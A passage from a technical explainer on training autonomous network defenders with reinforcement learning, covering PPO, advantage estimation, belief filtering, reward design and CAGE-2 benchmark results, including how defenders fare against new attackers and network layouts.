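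A good baseline depends on the situation. A defender that has already lost two servers will probably score badly whatever it does next, so a low score doesn't show that its next action was bad. PPO therefore trains a second neural network to estimate the *value function* V(h), the expected total reward from history h onwards under the current policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected total reward from taking it at h, minus V(h). A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that situation.

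### One round of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simple way to get several updates out of each batch of play. A round goes as follows:

1. The current policy plays a batch of episodes or parts of episodes. The program stores what the learner saw, its actions, their probabilities and the rewards.
2. The program uses the value function to estimate the advantage of every action in the batch.
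3. It goes through the batch several times, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering that of the others, within a limit.
4. It updates the value function to fit the rewards that actually followed, discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

In each round, Le and Stadler's defender for CAGE-2 played 100 episodes of 100 steps, then trained on that batch ten times. A training run had 400 rounds, or 4 million steps, which would take more than seven years at one action a minute.

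### Estimating advantages

The record of play contains the reward that followed each action, but not how much of that reward was due to the action. Suppose the attacker holds a server and the value network predicts a total reward of −8 for the rest of the episode. The defender restores the server, which gives a reward of −1, and the prediction for the remaining steps rises to −5. The predicted total is now −6 instead of −8, so restoring the server seems to have gained 2 points.

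This gain is the *temporal-difference error*:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)

where r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, gives later rewards less weight. The example uses γ = 1.

In the next step, an alarm goes off on another machine. The defender loses no points yet, but the prediction drops from −5 to −6, so δ is −1. The rest of the episode goes exactly as predicted. The defender's actual total is −7, only 1 point better than the original prediction. One episode isn't enough to tell whether the alarm was bad luck or went off because restoring the server left the other machine exposed.

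*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, is a compromise between the two figures. It adds up the errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0 the estimate is 2, and everything after the first step comes from the value network's prediction, which keeps the noise low but biases the estimate if the prediction is wrong. At λ = 1 the estimate is 1, the actual result minus the original prediction. This estimate does not depend on the value network being right, but it includes all the luck in the rest of the episode. At λ = 0.95 the estimate is 2 − 0.95 = 1.05.

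The discount has a similar effect. With γ = 0.99, effects more than about 100 steps away count for little, which hardly matters in a CAGE-2 episode of at most 100 steps. Combining the discount with λ = 0.95 makes the weights shrink much faster. If a decoy stops an exploit 40 steps after the defender placed it, the error at that step has a weight of only about 9% in the decoy's advantage. The decoy gets proper credit only if the value network has already learned to predict a better result when decoys are in place.

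Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and stand up, and usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. For standing up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that lower values sped up early learning but higher ones gave better final results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives 0.95 as a common starting point. Le and Stadler instead used the actual results for their defender, as with λ = 1.

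Low values of λ call for caution when information is hidden. Wierstra and colleagues trained their baseline only on actual results, because training predictions on later predictions can go badly wrong if the learner does not observe the full state. GAE relies on later predictions whenever λ is below 1. If the value network cannot distinguish a compromised machine from a healthy one, its errors feed into the advantages.

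Schulman and colleagues compute advantages with the value function from before the update. If the program first fitted the value network perfectly to the new batch, every δ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### Limiting each update

The gradient formula is valid only for play that comes from the current policy. After the first adjustment in step 3, the policy has changed and the batch is slightly out of date. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

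ρ = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

and tries to maximise the average of ρ × Â. At the start of the round ρ is 1 everywhere, and the first adjustment follows the ordinary policy gradient. Further adjustments become risky. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability always improves the objective, so repeated passes push the policy further and further on evidence from a few episodes.

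An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), sets a limit on how much the policy may change on average. This means solving a constrained optimisation problem in every round, which is complicated and slow. PPO puts the limit into the objective itself:

average of min( ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â )

The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which makes the limits 0.8 and 1.2.

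Suppose the old policy chose to restore a certain machine with probability 0.25 and the new policy does so with probability 0.35. The ratio is 1.4. If the advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 2.8 and the clipped term is 2.4. The objective takes the smaller value, 2.4. It has the same value at any probability above 0.30, so the gradient for this action is zero.

If the advantage is −2 instead, the two terms are −2.8 and −2.4. The smaller is −2.8, the unclipped one, so the gradient continues to push the probability down. An update can make a bad action more likely because all situations share the same parameters, and a change that helps in one may do harm in another. The minimum ensures that PPO can still correct such a mistake. With a probability that has fallen to 0.15, the pattern is reversed:

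| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no further push |
| −2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | pushed down |
| −2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no further push |
| +2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | pushed up |

*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) says that PPO removes the incentive to move far from the old policy. The clip does not strictly limit the ratio, though, because updates for other situations can still push it above 1.2.

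The limit is also relative to an action's probability at the start of each round, which slows the learning of rare actions. An untrained CAGE-2 defender chooses each of its 145 actions with a probability of about 0.7%. If every round multiplied an action's probability by exactly 1.2, the action would need 24 rounds to reach 50%.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result is 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2. Without any limit on policy changes, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Methods that subtract a penalty for changing the policy scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

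The results on 49 Atari video games were more mixed. PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER, a more complicated method. But by the end of training, ACER was ahead in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO's early popularity therefore had as much to do with speed and simplicity as with final performance. None of these tests involved an opponent that tries to exploit the policy.

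### Policies that randomise

The equilibrium defender in the guarding game guards A with probability 2/3. PPO can represent such a policy directly because its neural network outputs probabilities. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) points out that some value-based methods cannot. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that never randomises is as exploitable as possible.

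Deep Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, uses a neural network to predict the total reward for each action, whereas Elderman and colleagues used a table of estimates. The trained policy picks the action with the highest prediction. Training includes some random actions for exploration, but these are not part of the learned strategy.

The guarding game shows why better predictions would not solve the problem. Against the equilibrium attacker, guarding A and guarding B both lose 2/3 on average. A perfect Q-network would therefore give both actions the same value, and the defender could not work out from those values how often to choose each. In practice, small estimation errors would make one value higher, and the defender would always guard that host.

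Deep Q-learning makes better use of data than PPO because it can learn from play by older versions of the policy, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few passes. Mavroudis and colleagues describe value-based methods as generally more data-efficient but inconsistent in practice. Schulman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Q-learning with neural networks failed on many simple problems and was poorly understood.

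PPO can randomise its actions but may not learn to. Against the attacker that picks each host half the time, the expected reward of −1 + 0.5p increases with p, the probability of guarding A, so PPO will move towards guarding A every time. Mavroudis and colleagues warn that an adversary can probe a deterministic policy for weaknesses, and suggest adding randomness or switching between several policies.

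PPO can also include an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The entropy of a policy in a given situation is

S = −Σ π(a | h) × log π(a | h)

where the sum runs over all actions. For two actions, it is 0.69 when both are equally likely, 0.64 when the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. The program multiplies S by a coefficient c and adds it to the objective.

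The bonus mainly encourages exploration. Without it, a policy that succeeds early with one action may almost stop trying the others, and the batches then contain no evidence that another action would be better.

The entropy bonus also changes which policy is best. Against the half-and-half attacker, the defender now maximises −1 + 0.5p + cS, which gives p = 0.993 for c = 0.1 but only 0.73 for c = 0.5. The larger bonus makes the defender less predictable but lowers its score against this attacker.

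The entropy bonus favours equal probabilities whatever the hosts are worth, while the equilibrium depends on their values, so adding the bonus is not the same as finding an equilibrium. A very large bonus would lead to the half-and-half defender, which an attacker can exploit. Still, some extra randomness seems to help in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues note that the settings known to work in such games include a larger entropy bonus than is usual for one-player problems.

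### Memory and beliefs

The gradient formula uses the policy π_θ(a_t | h_t), which depends on the history h_t and not on the true state. The derivation therefore holds even when some information is hidden, but the neural network needs a way to take in the history.

The simplest way to give the policy memory is to give it the last few observations at once. In CAGE-2 an observation has 52 bits, so a stack of four has 208. A stack is enough when the missing information is recent. For example, a policy can work out how fast a pole is falling from two snapshots but not from one. A stack fails if the important event has dropped out of it. In Le and Stadler's model, the observations do not include the defender's own decoys, so a defender that placed one 20 steps ago would need a longer memory to know it is there.

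A *recurrent neural network* keeps a set of numbers as its memory. At every step it updates this memory with the new observation, so it can in principle preserve information from any point in the past. Wierstra and colleagues note that simple recurrent networks usually cannot learn connections between events more than about ten steps apart, because the training signal fades as it passes back through the steps. They used long short-term memory (LSTM), a design with adjustable gates that control what the network stores, keeps and forgets.

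Wierstra and colleagues' policy learned to balance a pole for more than 100,000 steps without seeing its speed. Earlier policy-gradient methods with memory had failed to get beyond 1,000. The value network also needs a memory, and Wierstra and colleagues gave their baseline its own LSTM.

Le and Stadler take another approach, in which the program works out what the hidden state might be before the policy chooses an action. Their method, BF-PPO, represents the defender's belief by a set of possible network states called particles. After each step it updates them as follows:

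1. Pick one of the old particles at random and set the simulator to that state.
2. Run the defender's last action in the simulator, which also makes the attacker's move.
3. If the simulated observation matches the real one, keep the resulting state as a new particle. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough new particles.

The program keeps states more often when they explain the observation well, so the particles approximate the belief Bayes' rule would give. It then picks one particle at random and passes it to the policy network, which PPO trains in the usual way.

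This procedure partly reintroduces a model. The program never uses the probabilities in T, but it must be able to set a simulator to any state and draw samples from there. It needs the simulator after training too, at every step of the defence. The simulator must also represent the attacker correctly. If a real attacker departed from the script and caused an observation that the script never could, no particle would match and the procedure would never end.

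Passing a single particle to the policy network also hides the defender's uncertainty. If 43% of the particles contain an intrusion on a certain server, the network receives a state with an intrusion 43% of the time and a state without one otherwise. Neither state directly shows that the evidence is unclear and that analysing the server would be worth a step.

BF-PPO still performed well against the CAGE-2 scripts. Le and Stadler compared it with CARDIFF, the top method on the challenge's leaderboard, which combines PPO with a hierarchy of policies. Over 100 steps against Meander, BF-PPO averaged −11.56 and CARDIFF −16.6. Against B-line, the scores were −12.82 and −13.76, a difference that could be partly chance, and over 30 steps they were nearly the same. A better estimate of the hidden state may matter more against Meander, which wanders through the whole network, than against B-line,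 which takes the shortest route. But the two defenders differ in more than the filter, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

### Doing without the value function

PPO's design has changed little since 2017. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to clipping, but still describes standard PPO as combining a clipped objective, a learned value function and generalised advantage estimation.

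The most prominent variant of PPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the value function. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 to train language models on mathematics. For each problem, the model produces a group of answers. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The policy update then uses PPO's clip.

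The same calculation could compare a defender's whole episodes. Four episodes with scores of −10, −12, −12 and −14 average −12 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. This avoids training a value network, which is appealing when hidden information makes values hard to predict. It also saves memory and computation, which matters more for a large language model than for the small neural networks of most CAGE-2 defenders.

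Comparing whole episodes has a drawback: all 100 actions in an episode get the same advantage, including the poor ones in a good episode. The value function is meant to distinguish between them. A program could instead compare different actions from the same point in an episode, but it would have to reset the simulator to that point repeatedly. If every episode in a group gets the same score, the program has no difference to learn from.

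### Where PPO falls short

Small steps along the gradient lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may be much better. For instance, a defender that has learned to restore every machine after an alarm may never discover a good way of using decoys if its first few attempts with them lower its score. The complexity results for hidden information also still apply to PPO. When training levels off, the score does not show how close the policy is to the best possible.

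PPO also learns little when rewards are rare. Suppose a player has ten actions to choose from at each step and gets a reward only after five particular actions in a row. Random play succeeds in one attempt in 100,000. A batch of 100 attempts will almost certainly contain no success, so PPO has no evidence of which actions were better. The CAGE-2 defender is in an easier position because it loses points at every step that the attacker holds an extra machine.

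Mavroudis and colleagues recommend adding intermediate rewards in such cases, but they warn that a poorly chosen reward can teach an agent to raise its score without doing its task. A defender that earns a point for every machine it cleans could earn more points by letting the attacker back in. One form of intermediate reward avoids this by adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is any score for how good a state is. If Φ counts the clean machines and γ is 1, the defender gains a point when it cleans a machine and loses it when the attacker retakes the machine. Schulman and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and others that such additions do not change which policy is best.

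PPO's results depend on its settings. In the 2017 robot tests, changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the average score from 0.82 to 0.70. Users must also choose the entropy coefficient, the batch size, λ and the number of passes, and values that suit a walking robot may not suit a network defender. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO's poor reputation in games with hidden information is partly due to bad settings in earlier comparisons, so they tried 50 combinations for each method in each game, with three random seeds per combination. Network defence studies rarely have the computing time for a search of that size with episodes as long as those in CAGE-2, so it is hard to tell whether a method that scores poorly is weak or badly tuned.

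## Training one side against a fixed opponent

When both sides learn, earlier play soon stops reflecting the opponent's current policy. Most researchers avoid this problem by training only one side, against an opponent that follows a script or a policy that has finished training.

### How the game becomes a one-player problem

Suppose the attacker's policy π_A never changes. Averaging over its possible moves gives a new transition function that depends only on the defender's action:

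T_fixed(s′, o_D | s, a_D) = Σ π_A(a_A | s) × T(s′, o_D | s, a_D, a_A)

The sum is over the attacker's actions. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses a simple attacker in an abstract simulator called Yawning Titan. The attacker attacks in 90% of steps and does nothing in the others, and its attacks always succeed. For the defender, this is equivalent to a hardware fault that occurs with probability 0.9 in every step.

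A one-player problem of this kind has a best policy, the best response to the frozen opponent, and standard software can search for it. Training also takes less computation because only one side has to learn. Research groups that use the same scripted opponent can compare scores. Such work is common. The papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed left out one kind of change more often than any other, and the review's example of this omission is assuming that the attacker is fixed.

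The disadvantage is that the best response to a predictable attacker can itself be predictable and so easy to exploit, as it was in the guarding game with two hosts.

### The CAGE-2 record

The organisers of CAGE-2 were able to evaluate sixteen of the eighteen entries. Kiely and colleagues ran each one for 1,000 episodes at each of the three episode lengths against B-line, Meander and Sleep. They sorted the entries into four classes:

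- Single-agent entries use one policy network in all nine tests.
- Hierarchical entries have several policies and a selector that decides which of them acts.
- Ensembles combine several separately trained policies into one defender.
- The remaining entries do not use deep reinforcement learning.

Kiely and colleagues judged the hierarchical entries the most capable. The winner, CARDIFF, from Cardiff University, was one of them. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) describes it as having one policy trained against B-line, another against Meander, and a hand-written rule that chooses between them during play.

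*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar design, with a rule based on recordings of both scripts' first moves. If the attacker scans two different machines within the first four steps, the rule classifies it as Meander. Otherwise, it is either B-line or no attacker. This rule picked the right script in every test, as did a small learned selector that kept a separate table of guesses for each sequence of observations. A selector trained with PPO had done much worse, recognising B-line 77% of the time after four steps and never recognising Meander.

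B-line takes nearly the same route in every episode, so a defender that trains against it sees few situations and can become too specialised. Foley and colleagues gave this defender an extra reward for reaching situations whose outcome it could not yet predict, a technique called curiosity. Curiosity did not help the Meander specialist, probably because Meander already forces the defender to deal with the whole network.

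The complete defender, with the small learned selector, averaged −13.0 against B-line and −17.6 against Meander over 100 steps. An earlier hierarchy from the same line of research scored −18.5 and −47.6. Most of the improvement came from the new specialists, which scored −13.1 and −21.2 with the old kind of selector.

These are average scores over 100 steps for several designs:

| Design | Against B-line | Against Meander |
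|---|---|---|
| One plain PPO policy | −17.2 | −22.9 |
| Ensemble of PPO ensembles | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| CARDIFF: two specialists and a fixed rule | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Two specialists and a small learned selector | −13.0 | −17.6 |
| KEEP: graph neural network | −14.9 | −16.8 |
| BF-PPO: a separate defender for each attacker | −12.8 | −11.6 |

The first three rows come from the organisers' tests, where the winner's lead was small. The averages for both attackers and all three episode lengths add up to −54.6 for CARDIFF, −56.9 for the ensemble and −57.1 for the next hierarchical entry. Using a hierarchy did not guarantee a good score, as one such entry averaged about −29.5 against Meander over 100 steps, worse than the plain PPO policy in the table.

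The hierarchical designs also benefit from their designers' advance knowledge that the test has only two active attackers. Foley and colleagues' rule for choosing a specialist relies on how those two begin. An attacker that started like Meander and later switched to B-line would face the wrong specialist for the rest of the episode.

Le and Stadler made even more use of this knowledge. They combined PPO with a belief filter (BF-PPO), trained one defender for each attacker and tested it only against that attacker. The filter also runs the attacker's script inside its simulator. CARDIFF has to work out which attacker it faces, so the comparison favours BF-PPO. But CARDIFF needs only a few steps to recognise the script, which seems too few to explain a 5-point gap against Meander over 100 steps.

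BF-PPO learned faster too. In four training runs with different random seeds, its scores soon levelled off, while CARDIFF's were still improving after 400 rounds. BF-PPO also beat CARDIFF against Meander in shorter episodes, scoring −4.22 to CARDIFF's −5.64 over 30 steps and −6.92 to −8.69 over 50. However, Le and Stadler compared BF-PPO only with the top method on the leaderboard, and the ensemble did better than both against B-line over 100 steps. They also left out methods that plan by tree search during the episode, because BF-PPO does all its learning beforehand.

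All these scores depend on good alerts. When Foley and colleagues hid the part of the observation that shows the attacker's access to each machine, their Meander specialist's score fell from −17.7 to −781. Hiding the signs of scanning lowered it only to −44.7. Reassuringly, this suggests that the defender responds to actual compromises, but it also means that the same policy could be nearly useless on a network with poor detection.

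More recent designs focus more on coping with other networks than on raising the CAGE-2 score. KEEP, published by King, Bowman and Huang in 2026, treats the network as a graph and is among the strongest of these designs. In tests by Potteiger and colleagues, it scored almost as well as CARDIFF on the original network. In 2024, Singh and colleagues proposed a hierarchical design for a team of defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge. Its scores cannot be compared directly with CAGE-2 scores because the two challenges count losses differently.

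### Attackers trained against a fixed defender

Freezing the defender instead turns the attacker's task into a one-player problem. Much of this work uses abstract simulators such as CyberBattleSim, in which the attacker already controls one machine and tries to spread. Foley and colleagues note that CyberBattleSim gives more weight than CybORG to finding passwords and data.

The attacker's rewards tend to come late, because it must make a long series of successful moves before it compromises anything valuable. In CyberBattleSim, Li and colleagues (2024) also rewarded the attacker for completing stages of an intrusion, so it needed less training.

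Potteiger and colleagues used the same general idea in CAGE-2 and found a serious weakness in the winning defender, CARDIFF. They trained attackers with PPO against frozen copies of CARDIFF and KEEP, kept the best of four training runs, and tested it for 1,000 episodes. They measured the share of steps in which the attacker successfully used Impact on the operational server. B-line and Meander scored 0% against both defenders. Against CARDIFF, an attacker trained with the ordinary CAGE-2 reward reached 3%, while one rewarded for progress reached 66%.

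This attacker had the same actions as the scripts and played on the same network. The problem did not show up on the leaderboard because neither script uses the kind of attack that CARDIFF fails to stop. The 3% result is just as important for anyone testing a defender, since a learned attacker may fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker trained badly.

KEEP was harder to beat. On the original network, the attacker trained against KEEP never disrupted the server, but it lowered KEEP's score to −42.1, compared with about −15 and −17 against the scripted attackers.

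### Dense and sparse rewards

A policy can also go wrong because its reward poorly reflects what the defender's owner wants. The CAGE-2 reward is *dense*, meaning that almost every situation has its own score. A *sparse* reward gives points only in a few situations, such as when the whole network is clean. Dense rewards give the learner more information about each step, but someone has to choose all the scores.

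Bates and colleagues tested whether this extra guidance is worth having. In Yawning Titan they compared five rewards:

- Sparse positive gives +1 for a step in which no machine is compromised.
- Sparse negative gives −1 for a step in which every machine is compromised.
- Sparse positive-negative combines the two.
- Dense negative gives −1 for each compromised machine.
- Complex dense negative adds penalties for the defender's actions, including 0.5 for restoring a machine and 0.25 for placing a decoy.

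The simulated networks were chains of 2 to 50 machines, and the attacker always entered at the same machine. The defender could scan, restore and, in the larger version of the game, place decoys. Bates and colleagues trained defenders with PPO and deep Q-learning, mostly using the software's default settings. They repeated each training run 25 times and tested every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

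Total rewards could not serve as the common measure, because a total of 80 under one reward and −500 under another say nothing about which network was safer. Bates and colleagues therefore counted compromised machines directly. Their *ground-truth score* for a step is

max(number compromised during the step, number compromised at its end)

Lower scores are better. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender immediately restores it, the score for that step is 3, although only 2 machines are compromised at the end. An ordinary simulator reports only the final 2, which leaves out the brief intrusion.

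The order of moves also matters. Bates and colleagues had the attacker go first, the defender go first, or the two move in random order, which sometimes gives the attacker two moves in a row. The table gives results for PPO with decoys available. The first column of numbers is an average over all network sizes and orders of play, and the other two are for 50 machines.

| Reward | Average score | Optimal training runs, attacker first | Score, random order |
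|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 25 of 25 | 26.98 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 25 of 25 | 18.04 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 0 of 25 | 32.39 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 0 of 25 | 31.44 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 0 of 25 | 33.10 |

When the attacker goes first, the best possible average score is 0.9, because the attacker compromises its entry point in 90% of steps before the defender can respond. The successful defenders reached this score by restoring a machine in all 100 steps. When the defender goes first, decoys make a perfect score of 0 possible, and most of the runs with the two better sparse rewards achieved it on 50 machines. The solutions are therefore very simple even though the networks have many machines, yet no run with a dense reward found them on the largest network.

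The random order was much harder. Even the best reward left an average of 18 of the 50 machines compromised, although the best single run got down to 0.94. With deep Q-learning, the two sparse positive rewards again had the lowest averages, 1.12 and 1.48, compared with 3.80 and 5.44 for the dense ones. When the defender went first, however, dense negative had a lower average than sparse positive-negative, 0.77 compared with 1.25.

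### Why a sparse reward can be easy to learn from

PPO learns little when rewards are rare. The sparse positive reward avoids this problem because every episode starts with a clean network, so the defender can earn a point in the first step. A good defender earns one in nearly every step. The reward is sparse because few states give a point, but those states occur often.

Sparse negative, by contrast, gives a defender less feedback as it improves, because it penalises only the loss of the whole network. A defender that usually keeps half the network clean may get no penalty and so have nothing to learn from. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend sparse rewards only when they match the defender's goal and occur often enough in training.

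Whether the reward is positive or negative matters little. Adding the same number to every step's reward leaves the best policy unchanged in episodes of fixed length. Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network earned 0 and a network with any compromise earned −1, and the results on 10 machines were nearly as good. A dense reward of +1 for each clean machine did about as badly as the dense penalty.

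PPO's settings may account for part of the gap. In the standard software, the policy and the value function share a limit on the size of each update. If the value function's errors are large, they use up most of the limit and the policy hardly changes. Bates and colleagues found this problem when they shifted the sparse reward by various constants, and the effect of the shift mostly disappeared after they separated the two networks and adjusted other settings. Dense penalties on 50 machines can reach −50 per step, so they could cause the same problem, and a smaller dense reward might have done better.

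The scoring also doesn't explain the whole difference. The ground-truth score ignores the disruption from restoring machines, which disadvantages complex dense negative because a defender trained on that reward learns to avoid that disruption. But dense negative, which has no action penalties, did just as badly on average.

### The smaller difference in CAGE-2

Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison against B-line in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE-2. Here the sparse positive reward gave a point when no machine was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet. The sparse negative reward took away a point for each successful Impact. The dense reward was the standard CAGE-2 one.

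In MiniCAGE, PPO defenders averaged 1.29 compromised machines with the sparse positive reward, 1.35 with the sparse positive-negative reward and 1.41 with the standard reward. The sparse rewards' advantage was much smaller than in Yawning Titan, and they carried more risk. In the worst 5% of cases, they averaged 3.11 and 2.93 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. Their results also varied more between training runs. With deep Q-learning, the standard reward again gave the best results in the worst cases. The finding that sparse rewards produce more reliable and less risky defenders is therefore well supported in Yawning Titan but not in MiniCAGE.

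The sparse positive defender mostly contained the attacker on user machines. The attacker held privileged access to enterprise servers an average of 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 under the standard reward, and to the operational server 0.33 times, compared with 8.12. However, the attacker carried out Impact more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. Whether the sparse positive reward is an improvement depends on how much worse a stopped factory is than a compromised server. Under the standard CAGE-2 scoring, sparse positive had a better median but a worse mean, which is consistent with a few episodes scoring very badly.

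The sparse positive defender also restored machines less often than the defender trained on the standard reward, 66 times per episode compared with 86, even though only the standard reward penalises restoring. This suggests that the standard-reward defender had not learned its task well. Its 86 restores alone would lose 86 points in an episode, while CARDIFF lost fewer than 14 points in total against the same attacker. The MiniCAGE experiment thus compares rewards for learners with default settings. A carefully tuned defender might not benefit from switching to the sparse positive reward.

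### Adding guidance without changing the goal

*Potential-based shaping* is the name for intermediate rewards of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is called the potential. They leave the best policy unchanged because nearly all the added terms cancel out. Over an episode of H steps, their discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(H−1)[γΦ(s_H) − Φ(s_{H−1})]

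= γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The defender's choices cannot affect the starting state, so the shaping adds the same amount to the expected total of every policy and does not change which policies are best.

Suppose Φ counts the clean machines, γ is 1 and 12 machines are clean at the start. Losing a machine and cleaning it again doesn't change the total shaping reward, however often it happens. Because Φ drops to 0 at the end, that total is always −12. Without this drop, the defender would gain from having more clean machines at the final step, and it might restore machines just before the end for that reason alone.

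The penalty for Restore in CAGE-2 cannot be written in this form, because it depends on the action and not just on the states before and after. The change to the goal is deliberate, because restoring a machine disrupts work. Other parts of the reward are harder to interpret. Bates and colleagues point out that a compromised operational server has the same penalty as a compromised enterprise server, 1 point per step, although the attacker is much closer to a 10-point Impact. A potential could express that closeness without changing the penalties.

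Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether a suitable potential Φ can be found when the defender sees only part of the network. The cancellation does not require the defender to see Φ. A simulator could calculate Φ from the true state during training, and the trained policy would not need it. Choosing a Φ that speeds up learning is harder.

Language models could automate some of this design work. In earlier research on robots, Potteiger and colleagues used a language model to fill in a template for rewards that track progress through a task. For CAGE-2, they designed the attacker's reward by hand, which took expert knowledge, and they leave automating reward design for network defence to future work.

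### Facing a different attacker

McFadden and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker changes after training. They trained defenders in MiniCAGE against B-line, against Meander, or against a mixture, and then tested each defender in all three conditions. The average scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
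| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained only against B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander as against B-line. A defender trained against both scripted attackers did better than the B-line defender against Meander and better than the Meander defender against B-line, but it did worse than each specialist against the attacker that specialist had trained on.

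On the mixture, training on both scripts made almost no difference. The mixed defender scored −60.2 and the B-line defender −61.4, with 95% confidence intervals of about −66 to −55 and −71 to −52. The first interval lies inside the second, although McFadden and colleagues describe the mixed defender as better in this test. The B-line defender's average combines an excellent result on one script with a very poor one on the other, so the mixed defender is the better of the two if its owner cares about the worst attacker. The Meander defender is about as good in that case.

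The absolute scores in this experiment are weak, but the comparison within the table is still informative. Even the defender trained on Meander lost 61 points against it, whereas CARDIFF lost about 17. Stronger defenders have shown the same fragility. In earlier tests by Foley and colleagues, the best B-line specialist scored −13.0 against B-line but −269.6 against Meander. Their Meander specialist transferred well, scoring −17.7 against Meander and −24.9 against B-line, perhaps because training against Meander exposed it to more of the network. The Meander defender of McFadden and colleagues transferred much less well, so training against the more wide-ranging attacker does not reliably prevent this fragility.

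*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Ramamurthy and Dhir, 2025) reports much better transfer. Its defender scored −20.8 against Meander after training only on B-line, and −15.9 against B-line after training only on Meander. The defender represents the network as a graph of machines and subnets, which a neural network summarises before PPO chooses an action.

These scores are much higher than −104.1 and −79.0, but the experiments aren't directly comparable because the defenders had different neural networks, training procedures and versions of the simulator. Ramamurthy and Dhir also give no score for the same defender against the attacker it trained on, so the loss from switching attackers is unknown. Another reason for caution is that a related version of the defender, trained on both scripts, scored −41.8 against B-line on the standard network, much worse than the −15.9 of the version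 that hadn't trained against B-line. The graph design may well help with new attackers, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Facing a different network

The advantage of a graph is clearer when the computer network changes. An ordinary policy receives its observations as a list in a fixed order. If the list changes, the signals for an important server may arrive in the positions used for a user machine during training. Ramamurthy and Dhir shuffled the order of the machines in CAGE-2 without changing the computer network. CARDIFF's score fell from −13.2 to −699.1 against B-line and from −16.3 to −520.5 against Meander.

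The graph defender's scores stayed exactly the same, because its description of the network doesn't depend on the order of the machines. But on the unshuffled network, it scored lower than CARDIFF against both attackers, with −41.8 and −20.5.

Ignoring the order is not enough for a defender to adapt to a very different layout. Ramamurthy and Dhir generated random networks and trained a defender on between 4 and 1,024 of them. The best version scored −28.8 with 64 networks, −47.7 with 128 and −178.3 with 1,024. Training lasted about 20,000 episodes in every case, or roughly 5,000 per network with 4 networks and 20 with 1,024. The decline may therefore be due as much to too little training on each network as to a limit of the design. Ramamurthy and Dhir estimate that their method already needs 3 to 10 times as much training as other leading defenders to perform as well.

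In one test, the network changed halfway through an episode. At step 75, an ordinary PPO defender was losing 2.8 points per step, close to the test's maximum of 3, while the graph defender was losing 1.3. The graph defender had already trained on the new layout, so the test shows that it can switch between known networks, but not whether it can handle unfamiliar ones.

On a larger network, a defender can also score well because the scripted attacker is too slow. With 1,000 machines, the graph defender averaged −2.4 against Meander and −50.8 against B-line. Meander tries to take over each subnet before moving on, so it had little chance of reaching anything valuable in 100 steps, and the −2.4 is weak evidence that the defence was good.

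### Facing new capabilities

An attacker can also gain abilities that did not exist when the defender was trained. Potteiger and colleagues added two actions to CAGE-2. One floods a machine with traffic, and the other is a stealthier exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They then trained an attacker to use these actions against a frozen KEEP defender.

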